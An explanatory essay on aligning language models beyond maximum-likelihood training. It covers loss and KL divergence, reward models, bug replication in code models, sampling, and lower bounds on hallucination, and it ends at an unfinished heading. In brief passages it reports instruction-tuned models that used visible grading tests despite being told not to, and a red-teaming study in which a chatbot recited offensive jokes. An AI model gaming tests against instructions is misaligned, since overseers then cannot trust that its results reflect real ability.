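# Aligning language models with training signals beyond likelihood, and whether scale makes this more urgent

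## Likelihood, human values and the argument that connects them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Since it has a probability for every possible continuation, it can also write by repeatedly picking a continuation and adding it to the text. ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes modern AI as a variety of methods that mostly use the product of one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text.

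Users, however, usually want true, useful and safe answers rather than predictions, and a good predictor of internet text will also predict insults, hoaxes and broken code. Korbak (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, takes aligning a language model to mean constraining its output to satisfy certain human preferences and making the preferred behaviour more likely. We need some mathematics before considering whether training for accurate prediction can achieve that by itself, and whether the answer changes as models become more powerful.

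### Tokens, likelihood and loss

Before a language model processes a text, a small program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokens are whole words, and others are fragments. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, treats next-token prediction as next-word prediction for simplicity, which is mostly harmless, though the two can differ. Xu, Liu and colleagues found in *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) that up to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese do not line up with token boundaries. When a prompt stops in the middle of a token, leading models put about a thousand times less probability on the correct continuation.

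Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ be a document of $T$ tokens. The probability of the whole document is the product of its next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

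Here $x_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. The sum is the log-likelihood of the document, and maximum-likelihood training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize its average over the training text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) called this the dominant approach to both pretraining and fine-tuning language models.

Practitioners usually flip the sign and call the result a loss, which training reduces. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". It takes the probability the model assigns to each target token, such as "chocolate" after "I really like", and averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. That average is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "really" a probability of 0.01, "like"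 0.2 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative logarithms are 4.61, 1.61 and 3.00, and the loss is 3.07 per token. Raising $e$ to that power gives a perplexity of about 21.5, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 21 or 22 tokens. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model predicts it with certainty, and the penalty grows without limit as the token's predicted probability approaches zero.

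Software produces a response by sampling from the model's probabilities. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, has the model compute new probabilities, and draws again. A token with a probability of 0.05 is therefore drawn about one time in twenty. Operators can also sharpen the distribution so that probable tokens are drawn more often, or always take the most probable one.

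### Why a lower loss means a closer copy

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions $q$ and $p$ over the same set of texts, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the standard definition:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

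It equals zero when the two distributions agree and is positive otherwise. The order matters: swapping $q$ and $p$ generally gives a different number.

Now let $q$ be the distribution of the training text and $p_\theta$ the distribution of the model. Counting per document, the expected loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_x q(x) \log p_\theta(x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)$ splits this into two parts:

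$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{-\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \;\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy depends only on the text, so any change to the model that lowers the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the same result for prompts and completions in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, and add that the loss and the divergence have the same gradient (direction of steepest change). The two objectives therefore agree at every step of training as well as at the end.

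Suppose that in some corpus "I really like" continues with "chocolate" nine times out of ten and with "liquorice" once. A model that assigns these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325 on that token, all of it entropy. A model that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 gives the actual next word a higher probability nine times out of ten, yet its average loss is 0.470, and the extra 0.145 is the KL divergence. The loss is lowest when the model matches the corpus's proportions. For maximum-likelihood training on fixed text, the target distribution (the distribution towards which an objective pulls the model) is therefore the distribution of the text.

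### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining applies this loss to a very large general corpus and produces a base model. Base models continue text, which is not quite the same as answering. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, which Meta released in 2024, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then mentioned the governor of Florida and John McCain, and went on to an executive order, an internet gambling act and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

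Post-training covers everything done to a model after pretraining. Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model demonstrations, such as questions with good answers, and uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. Preference fine-tuning works on whole responses and teaches the model which ones people prefer and which kinds to avoid. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and reinforces what succeeds. According to Lambert, post-training took only about 5% of the computation used for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and developers have since increased that share dramatically.

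Preference fine-tuning and learning from verifiable rewards both rely on a reward, a number that scores an output for how well it meets some standard. If $r(y)$ is the reward of an output $y$, and one leaves the prompt out of the notation, the basic objective is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\,[\,r(y)\,]$$

The likelihood loss averages over existing text, while the expected reward averages over text the model produces, as the symbol under the expectation indicates. An output that appears in no corpus can therefore still receive a good or bad score.

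### Undesired content and the measurement of values

Undesired content is output that people would not want from a model. Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods, offensive comments, private information about identifiable people, and low-quality or buggy code. Korbak's thesis adds social bias, which arises partly because some groups write far more of the internet than others. Millière also includes information hazards, which are accurate information that someone could use to cause harm, such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Context matters too, since the same invented story can be welcome in fiction but unwelcome as an answer to a factual question.

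Millière, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, separates the normative problem of which values a system's behaviour ought to follow from the technical problem of steering its behaviour towards them. Korbak sets the normative problem aside and uses "human preferences" to mean the preferences of the people who design the system. Much of the technical literature does something similar, often implicitly. Even with that simplification, developers must turn preferences into data before using them in training, and they have mainly done this in three ways.

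One way is to use an automatic score. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used three such scores to train models of 124 million parameters, which was very small even then. For offensive language, they used the probability of toxicity according to Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments labelled by humans. For privacy, they used a detector called Scrubadub to count names, email addresses, card numbers and similar details per character of text. For code, they counted violations of PEP8, the Python style guide. The difference between score and value is clearest in the code task, since a program can follow every layout rule and still compute the wrong answer.

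Human ratings get closer to what people think, at greater expense. Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, because most people find it easier to pick the better answer than to decide whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1. Developers then train a reward model, i.e. a model that predicts such judgements, commonly on the assumption that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

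Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a large gap makes the preference nearly certain. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the reward model never learns whether an answer is good in absolute terms. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a rater who prefers a cautious answer to a medical question over a short one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same person would judge two longer answers, so the reward model's estimates of these are guesses. Another AI model can also supply the comparisons, in which case the reward reflects human preferences only indirectly, through that model's judgement.

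Written principles are the most direct statement of values, but they are also the hardest to use as they stand. Under the best-known set, a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Millière points out that these norms conflict. A refusal may prevent harm but be unhelpful, and withholding dangerous knowledge may be less than honest. A person or a model must interpret the principles in each case to produce a label or a score.

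Scores, ratings and principles are all proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people value. Zhao writes that a reward "is not the same thing as human values", and Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A training signal, in the broad sense, is any information used in training to determine which outputs to make more or less probable. Each of these proxies can serve as a training signal, and so can the occurrence of a sentence in the corpus.

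### The argument

The argument for going beyond likelihood is directed at raw likelihood, which means maximum-likelihood training on text that nobody has selected, labelled, weighted or rewritten according to what people want a model to say. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same likelihood loss, but on answers that people chose because they were good, so it doesn't count as raw likelihood. Song and colleagues show that even some forms of reinforcement learning amount to likelihood training on the model's own rewarded outputs. In both cases the formula is unchanged, and human judgement enters through the choice of text. Raw likelihood is somewhat idealised, since developers commonly filter a corpus before using it.

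Versions of the argument are common in the literature. In one of the plainest, Korbak argues that the training objective gives models an incentive to imitate their training text, and that internet text contains things people would prefer a model not to imitate, so the objective conflicts with human preferences unless every text is an example of desired behaviour. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), a study of how models write programs, likewise presents alignment techniques as necessary because the incentive to predict the next token is insufficient. Adding the claim about scale gives the argument three premises and a conclusion.

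1. Maximum-likelihood training copies its text: it pulls the model towards the distribution of the training text, whatever that text contains.
2. The text contains undesired content, and clean text would not put an end to errors.
3. Greater model power makes the problem worse.
4. Therefore training needs a further signal that carries human judgement, and needs it more as models become more powerful.

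The copying premise rests on the mathematical identity between loss and KL divergence, and on the empirical assumption that real training gets reasonably close to the minimum loss.

The claim that ordinary text contains undesired content can be tested empirically once people agree on what to count. The claim about clean text is partly empirical, and partly mathematical because a model must estimate a distribution from a finite sample. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors, describes one mechanism in which a corpus mentions some facts far more often than others and the model's probabilities reflect the imbalance. Removing insults and hoaxes from the corpus would not correct this imbalance.

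The premise about power combines several claims. More powerful models might produce undesired content more often, which is an empirical question with mixed evidence. They might also be harder to correct afterwards, which is empirical too. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2023 that large models resist forgetting their training data, and that this resistance increases with size. Finally, each mistake might do more harm because people entrust more to a capable model. This could be true even if the rate of mistakes fell.

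There is no single measure of a model's "power". One candidate is the base model's loss on held-out text. OpenAI published these figures for its models in November 2026, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. But thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that the measure leaves out post-training, and reads the same figures as showing that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A model can thus become much more powerful while its likelihood loss hardly changes.

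The conclusion is an inference that depends on how broadly one defines "signal". If choosing or rewriting the training text counts, then even someone who blames the text rather than the loss can accept the conclusion. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, reports that discussion of misbehaving AI in the pretraining text can make the finished model less aligned. If only rewards and penalties count, the conclusion is much stronger, and the premises may not support it.

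## Why a model trained on likelihood copies the unwanted parts of its text

Suppose the same request for help appears many times in a corpus. Polite replies follow it 90% of the time, rude ones 8% and abusive ones 2%. If we treat each kind of reply as a single possible output, the model's expected loss on this prompt is

$$L = -0.90\log p_{\text{polite}} - 0.08\log p_{\text{rude}} - 0.02\log p_{\text{abusive}}$$

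A developer who wants a pleasant assistant would like the probability of abuse to be as low as possible. The table gives the loss in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when the model moves probability from abuse to polite replies.

| Polite | Rude | Abusive | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.375 |
| 91% | 8% | 1% | 0.379 |
| 91.9% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.416 |
| 92% | 8% | 0% | infinite |

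The loss is lowest when the model matches the corpus, in which one reply in fifty is abusive. Cutting the model's probability of abuse to 0.1% makes polite replies slightly more probable, which lowers the average loss by about 0.019 nats. But it also makes the corpus's abusive replies much less probable, which raises the average loss by about 0.060 nats. The net increase of 0.041 nats is the KL divergence between the corpus and the model.

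Training moves the model's probabilities toward the corpus shares in small steps. A language model computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. If $q_i$ is an option's share of the corpus and $p_i$ is its probability under the model, the slope of the loss with respect to that option's score is $p_i - q_i$. If an abusive reply has a 2% share and the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, the slope is $0.001 - 0.02 = -0.019$. Because the slope is negative, the next training step raises the abusive reply's score. The slope is zero only when $p_i = q_i$, and it does not depend on what the reply says.

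Real models never reach the infinite loss in the last row, because converting scores to probabilities never produces an exact zero. But this limit still explains why the objective discourages a model from leaving anything out. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) points out that, when the data is noisy, log loss requires the model to put probability on every reference text, including invalid ones.

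However, the loss is quite flat near the point where the model's rate of abuse matches the corpus's. Halving that rate raises the loss by only 0.004 nats, so a model could be much more polite and still predict the corpus almost as well. But likelihood training has no term that rewards less abuse, so nothing offsets even this small increase.

### How closely real models match their text

The calculation assumes that training gets near the minimum. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting models' errors, notes that output probabilities there reflect frequencies in the training data. It is less obvious whether this holds for whole answers as well as single tokens, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

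Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this at Apple in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled several answers to each question from models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and used another model to group answers with the same meaning. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the tested model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated. On questions where about 70% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time. They suggest this is because a simple adjustment would lower the loss of a systematically overconfident model, and pretraining would probably have found it. Calibration broke down after instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, and when base models reasoned step by step before answering.

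This is good evidence that likelihood training shapes the frequencies of meanings as well as words. It doesn't show that models match their corpora, because a model can have the right confidence on average and still be wrong about particular prompts. When models depart from their corpora, they don't necessarily favour good content. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of recommendation systems built on the same architecture as language models. It shows how such a system can magnify small differences in frequency, so that popular items get more than their share.

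Training text does contain unwanted material for a model to match. *What's in the Box?* (2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages used for training, even after filtering. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced another large corpus, described some such material as almost inevitable at that scale. The paper expressed doubt that removing such content was the right approach, since a person can read a racist text, understand it and decide not to adopt its views. It expressed the hope that models would learn to do the same.

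The probability a language model assigns to an abusive reply in a given context is also its probability of writing that reply. Training on likelihood alone can therefore teach the model that abuse is common in one setting and rare in another, but it cannot teach the model to expect abuse in a setting and refrain from producing it there. Korbak compares this problem to what AI safety researchers call outer alignment, the question of whether an objective captures what its designers want, as opposed to whether training achieves that objective.

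### Errors of different weight, poor examples and drift

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, sets out three related complaints about likelihood. The team was fine-tuning models to summarise Reddit posts, using summaries that the posters had written themselves, so the complaints apply even to text that people have gathered for a particular task.

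The first objection to likelihood in "Learning to summarize from human feedback" is that it does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Suppose the reference summary has the word "Tuesday" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5. The loss on that word is 0.693 whether the other half of the probability is on "Tues." or on "Thursday". Training on enough text does separate the two cases, because other writers sometimes use the abbreviation, but the separation depends on how often people write each word, not on how much harm a mistake would do.

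Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) revive this objection in *Beyond Tokens*, with the example of a model penalised for "mom" where the text has "mother". They trained Llama 3 8B further on roughly 8,000 sentences and counted related nouns as correct too. One variant, which learned from more general nouns such as "dessert" for "cake", predicted ordinary held-out text better than models given standard training on the same sentences. But this approach requires somebody to decide which differences are trivial. The paper's synonyms for "cake" include "pie" and "cookie", and substituting either in a recipe would be a serious mistake.

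A summariser trained on likelihood has to spread its probability over all the human summaries in its training data, including the careless ones. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 7. Summaries that people had written of their own posts got the top mark 23% of the time, and those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such summaries got it 20% of the time, so imitation had brought the model close to the standard of its examples. When the team trained a model of the same size further with human judgements, its summaries got the top mark 45% of the time.

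In that experiment, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a likelihood-trained model ten times as large. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, though length explained only about a third of the gap at 6.7 billion parameters. These models are now very old, so the numbers are useful mainly as an early measurement of what a model fails to learn by imitating text.

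The last complaint concerns drift. During training the model predicts each token from text that humans wrote, but when it generates text it predicts from its own earlier output. A slightly odd token becomes part of the context, which makes the next prediction less reliable. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study this through entropy, the model's uncertainty about its own next token. If a model's divergence from human text is $\varepsilon$, a known bound lets its entropy at step $t$ differ from its loss on human text by as much as

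$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the permitted gap is 0.11 nats at the first token and about 1.01 nats at the hundredth. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that, in the worst case, even a small loss gives little control over what a model generates.

The worst case may not occur, so Cao and colleagues also measured the drift. They had base models from four families continue Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' uncertainty rose as they wrote, while their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Larger models drifted about as much as smaller ones on prose and less on code. So matching the corpus one token at a time does not guarantee that whole documents will match it, and some of the resulting errors would occur even if the training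 text were clean.

### The most likely continuation and the most preferable one

The most likely continuation of a prompt $x$ is the output $y$ with the highest probability $p(y \mid x)$, and the most preferable is the one with the highest reward $r(x,y)$. In the example of the request for help, the two are the same because most people in that corpus were polite. They differ when the prompt itself makes a worse output more likely.

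Code shows this well because programs can be tested. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took correct solutions to short Python problems and reversed one operator in the opening lines, such as changing a plus to a minus. They then had models finish the programs. CodeGen-2B, a code model of the time, passed the tests 54.9% of the time after the original opening and 3.1% of the time after the altered one. Given only the problem description, it passed 9.3% of the time. A sensible programmer would have discarded the faulty lines and done at least as well as with the description alone.

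Imitation of bad code explains only part of this fall. The model had to continue the altered openings as they stood, and some are hard or even impossible to continue into a working program. When Dinh and colleagues had a second model rewrite the suspicious line first, the pass rate rose to 24.9%, still less than half the original figure.

Faults in the context harm later models' performance less, but the effect has not gone away. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both released in 2024, on adapting code to a new setting. Both models succeeded 53.2% of the time when the code contained mistakes left over from its old setting. When they wrote the missing parts from scratch, GPT-4o succeeded 68.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 71.1%. The tasks differ from those of Dinh and colleagues, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both models also had extensive post-training,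 so likelihood alone cannot account for their results.

### Code models that have seen the bug, the fix or both

When a model makes a mistake after a faulty prompt, it may be copying its training text or making an error of its own. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) came closer to distinguishing the two by using 546 real bugs in Java projects that the developers had later corrected. A model received the code before the faulty line and had to write that line. GPT-4o wrote the corrected line exactly in 27.7% of cases and the historical bug exactly in 27.8%. Of its completions that resembled the bug more than the fix, 83% were identical to the bug. That looks a lot like memorisation, but OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's training data, so nobody outside the company can check which versions of the code the model had seen.

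Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, dealt with this by choosing models whose code corpus is public. They searched The Stack v2, a 68-terabyte collection of source code, for the buggy and fixed versions of 16,899 Java statements, each with some surrounding code. A compact index made the search feasible. It rarely produces false matches, but it can't show how often a model saw a given snippet.

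They then tested preferences by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens of the buggy and fixed versions after the same preceding code. They also had the model write five completions and checked whether any matched the bug or the fix exactly. The table gives the probability results for StarCoder2-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. The minimum probability is that of the least likely token in a statement.

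| Versions in the corpus | Share of pairs | Fix preferred by perplexity | Fix preferred by minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 57% | 76% |
| Both | 13% | 51% | 73% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 44% | 78% |
| Only the fix | 14% | 62% | 68% |

When the models wrote completions, they produced the bug more often than the fix in all four groups. Exact copies of the bug were most common where the corpus contained only the bug and least common where it contained neither version. Having only the fix in the corpus helped the StarCoder2 models a little and SmolLM3, a smaller model, hardly at all.

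Because the minimum probability favours the fix everywhere, Al-Kaswan and colleagues believe the model "knows" that the fix should be more probable, even though sampling can still produce the bug. However, the minimum is a questionable measure of knowledge.

The score based on a single weak token ranks the fix above the bug more often when the model was trained only on the bug (78%) than when it was trained only on the fix (68%). A measure of what the model learned from the corpus should show the opposite. Sampling also depends on the probability of the whole statement, which a single weak token does not determine. Perplexity is closer to that probability because it takes in every token, and it does follow exposure, ranking the fix higher 62% of the time when the corpus contains the fix and 44% when it contains the bug instead. Fixes also tend to be longer than bugs, and a longer statement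 has more places where a sample can depart from it. Some of the gap between scores and output may therefore come from the choice of score.

The results support a looser version of the copying premise than the 90/8/2 example. Exposure to a bug makes the bug more likely, but if models simply matched frequencies, fixes would also dominate where the corpus contains only the fix, and they did not. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that bugs are natural for programmers to write, so a model can learn to write a bug from other code without having seen that particular line. The groups also differ in more than exposure. Bugs that appeared in the corpus without their fixes had survived for 14,152 commits (saved changes to a project) on average, more than twice the overall mean of 6,169, and a bug that lasts so long may be unusually easy to mistake for correct code.

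### What a good prompt can do

This problem may not require more training. A base model has also learned polite replies and correct code, so perhaps the operator only has to ask for them.

Prompts work because they change the probability of each kind of reply. Suppose the operator puts a courteous introduction before the request for help. Suppose also that, in the corpus, such introductions are five times as common before polite replies as before rude ones, and ten times as common before polite replies as before abusive ones. A model that has learned these associations will reply politely 98.0% of the time, rudely 1.7% and abusively 0.2%. The introduction cuts abusive replies to about a ninth of their former level without any training.

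At that rate, a million replies would still include about 2,200 abusive ones. The user's words are also part of the prompt, so they can change the odds again after the introduction. If a user writes something that is fifty times as common before abuse as before other replies, and its effect is independent of the introduction's, the probability of abuse rises back to almost 10%.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes how DPG, an early chatbot made by prompting a language model, recited offensive jokes in response to another language model's questions. One of the jokes, about dyslexic people, occurred 546 times in the training corpus, and the prompt did not prevent DPG from reciting it.

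Explicit prohibitions do not always work, even on models trained to follow instructions. *Artificial or Just Artful?* gave five such models 148 hard programming tasks, sometimes with the tests that would grade the program, and in some cases told them not to use the tests. Without the tests, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% of the tasks at the first attempt. With all the tests visible, they solved between 37.2% and 54.7%, including in the runs with the prohibition. This is a severe test of prompting, since people would also find it hard to ignore a useful hint they had read, but it does show that other text in a prompt can weaken the effect of an instruction.

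### What cautious sampling can do

Operators can also leave the prompt alone and sharpen the model's distribution by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of $\tau$, each probability becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the 90/8/2 split becomes roughly 99.2%, 0.8% and 0.05%. Top-p sampling instead keeps just enough of the most probable options to reach a chosen total probability. At 95%, it would keep the polite and rude replies and remove the abusive one. Real systems apply these rules in the same way, but to tokens rather than whole replies.

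Cautious sampling favors the more probable options whether or not they are correct, so it reduces unwanted output when that output is rare and increases it when it is common. If a faulty prompt makes a bug 60% likely and the correct line 40% likely, a temperature of 0.5 raises the bug to 69%, and always choosing the most probable option raises it to 100%. The completions that Al-Kaswan and colleagues collected already came from moderately cautious sampling, with a temperature of 0.8 and top-p at 95%. Guo and colleagues sampled several completions and kept the one most similar to the others, which made the output more consistent but not significantly more correct.

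Stiennon and colleagues note that searching for high-probability text can greatly improve quality but can also lead to repetition. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures reduce the drift in long texts but also make the output less varied and increase the loss on human writing. A list of banned phrases adds some human judgement, but only crudely. In the DPG experiment, a classifier judged 46.3% of the replies containing the word "invisibility" to be offensive, so banning the word would have removed more harmless replies than offensive ones.

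Prompting and cautious sampling can make a base model much more useful, and may be enough for some purposes, but neither changes the parameters $\theta$. A prompt changes the model's input, and a sampling rule changes how software picks text from the model's probabilities. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep its prompt and sampling settings in place, though it cannot control what users type. Anyone who downloads the model can remove both and get the 90/8/2 distribution back.

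## Why error-free text would not be enough

Removing every falsehood, insult and faulty program from a corpus before training would not guarantee that a model never produces them. A model that exactly matched the distribution behind the clean text would never do so, but training uses only a finite sample from that distribution. The model must also assign probabilities to sentences outside the sample. Some of those sentences are false, and the sample does not show which ones.

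Kalai, Nachum and colleagues used this observation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to derive a lower bound on how often a base model makes errors, including hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods. Both this paper and the revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), assume that the training text contains no errors.

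### Generating text and recognising errors

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible strings into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to the strings in $\mathcal{E}$.

They compare this rate with performance on a simpler task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier sees a string and decides whether it is valid. Half of the test strings come from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked at random, each with equal probability. Any language model can do this task. It accepts a string as valid if it gives the string a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test strings it gets wrong, then

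$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The last term is $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of strings the model accepts, $\hat p(\mathcal{A})$ is the total probability the model gives them, and $p(\mathcal{A})$ is their true share of the text.

A small invented world shows how the terms fit together. Every text in it states that a certain person was born on a certain day of the year. There are 1,000 people, who come up equally often, and 365 days, so there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays. It has also learned the names of the other 200 people and how often they come up, but their birthdays were not in its training data, so it gives each of them an equal probability of being born on any day.

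The model accepts the 800 statements it has learned and rejects everything else, because each remaining statement has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000. It rejects a fifth of the valid test strings and accepts none of the errors, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 10%. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is 1/364, or about 0.3%. The 800 accepted statements make up 80% of both the text and the model's output, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound implies that at least 19.7% of the model's statements will be false, and the actual figure is 19.9%.

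The proof starts from $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, which equals the share of valid text that the model rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the model's total probability for these errors is at least their share of $\mathcal{E}$. The model rejects a share $1-p(\mathcal{A})$ of valid text and gives all rejected strings a total probability of $1-\hat p(\mathcal{A})$. These two quantities differ by at most $\delta$. Each rejected string has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so valid strings account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the rejected strings' total probability, and the rest falls on errors.

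The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, as with dates. For true-or-false statements it is about 1, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

### Why likelihood training keeps the model calibrated

The term $\delta$ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is zero whenever the model's probabilities match the text in total at one threshold, while full calibration requires a match at every level of confidence.

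Likelihood training tends to make $\delta$ small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all accepted strings by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. The slope of the expected loss with respect to that factor is $\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})$, the same difference between model probability and corpus share that drove the abusive replies back up to 2%. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in the factor lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small $\delta$. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly, although they measured calibration differently.

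The model in the invented world could avoid errors by never mentioning the 200 people. Then $\delta$ would be 20%, and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. But a fifth of new text is about those people, so the model's expected loss would be infinite. It could instead cut their share of its statements from 20% to 2%, which would lower its error rate to about 2% and raise its expected loss by 0.298 nats per statement. Likelihood training pushes the model to mention these people as often as they appear in the text, whether or not it has learned their birthdays.

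### Facts that appear only once

Users usually ask about a particular person, so Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to prompts. They then consider what they call arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer and the answers to other questions don't help predict it. "I don't know" also counts as valid. For such facts, the error rate depends on the singleton rate $\text{sr}$, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the corpus. If 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear only once, a base model should answer at least about 20% of birthday questions incorrectly.

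Singletons, the people whose birthdays appear only once in the corpus, matter because they show how much the corpus has missed. The model may still have learned every one of those birthdays. If we remove one example at random, the remaining text has no other example about that person exactly when the person appeared once, so the share of singletons estimates the chance that the next example will be about somebody new. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The errors fall on people who are absent from the corpus, and each person counts in proportion to how often their birthday is asked about. Albert Einstein's birthday appears many times, so models seldom get it wrong.

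The figure of 20% leaves out some smaller terms. For $N$ training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, or 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta = 0$, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, while a hundred million guarantee 18.0%. The bound cannot be much higher than this for large corpora, because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate.

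In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that adding honest admissions of ignorance to the clean corpus would solve the problem. When "I don't know" appears in a text, it reflects what the writer did not know. Obituary writers usually know the date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will state a date about as often as they do, even though it lacks their knowledge.

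The theorem builds on a 2024 result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which did not include prompts or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the older bound becomes vacuous when the corpus is large enough relative to the number of statements it leaves out, and derives new lower bounds to complement that bound.

Some errors on clean text come from the model's limitations rather than from missing facts. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. It must treat "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" alike, so it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, reliably found the single D by spelling the word out. Better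 models can eliminate errors like these, but reasoning cannot supply a person's birthday that the model has never seen and cannot infer.

### What a model gives up to avoid errors

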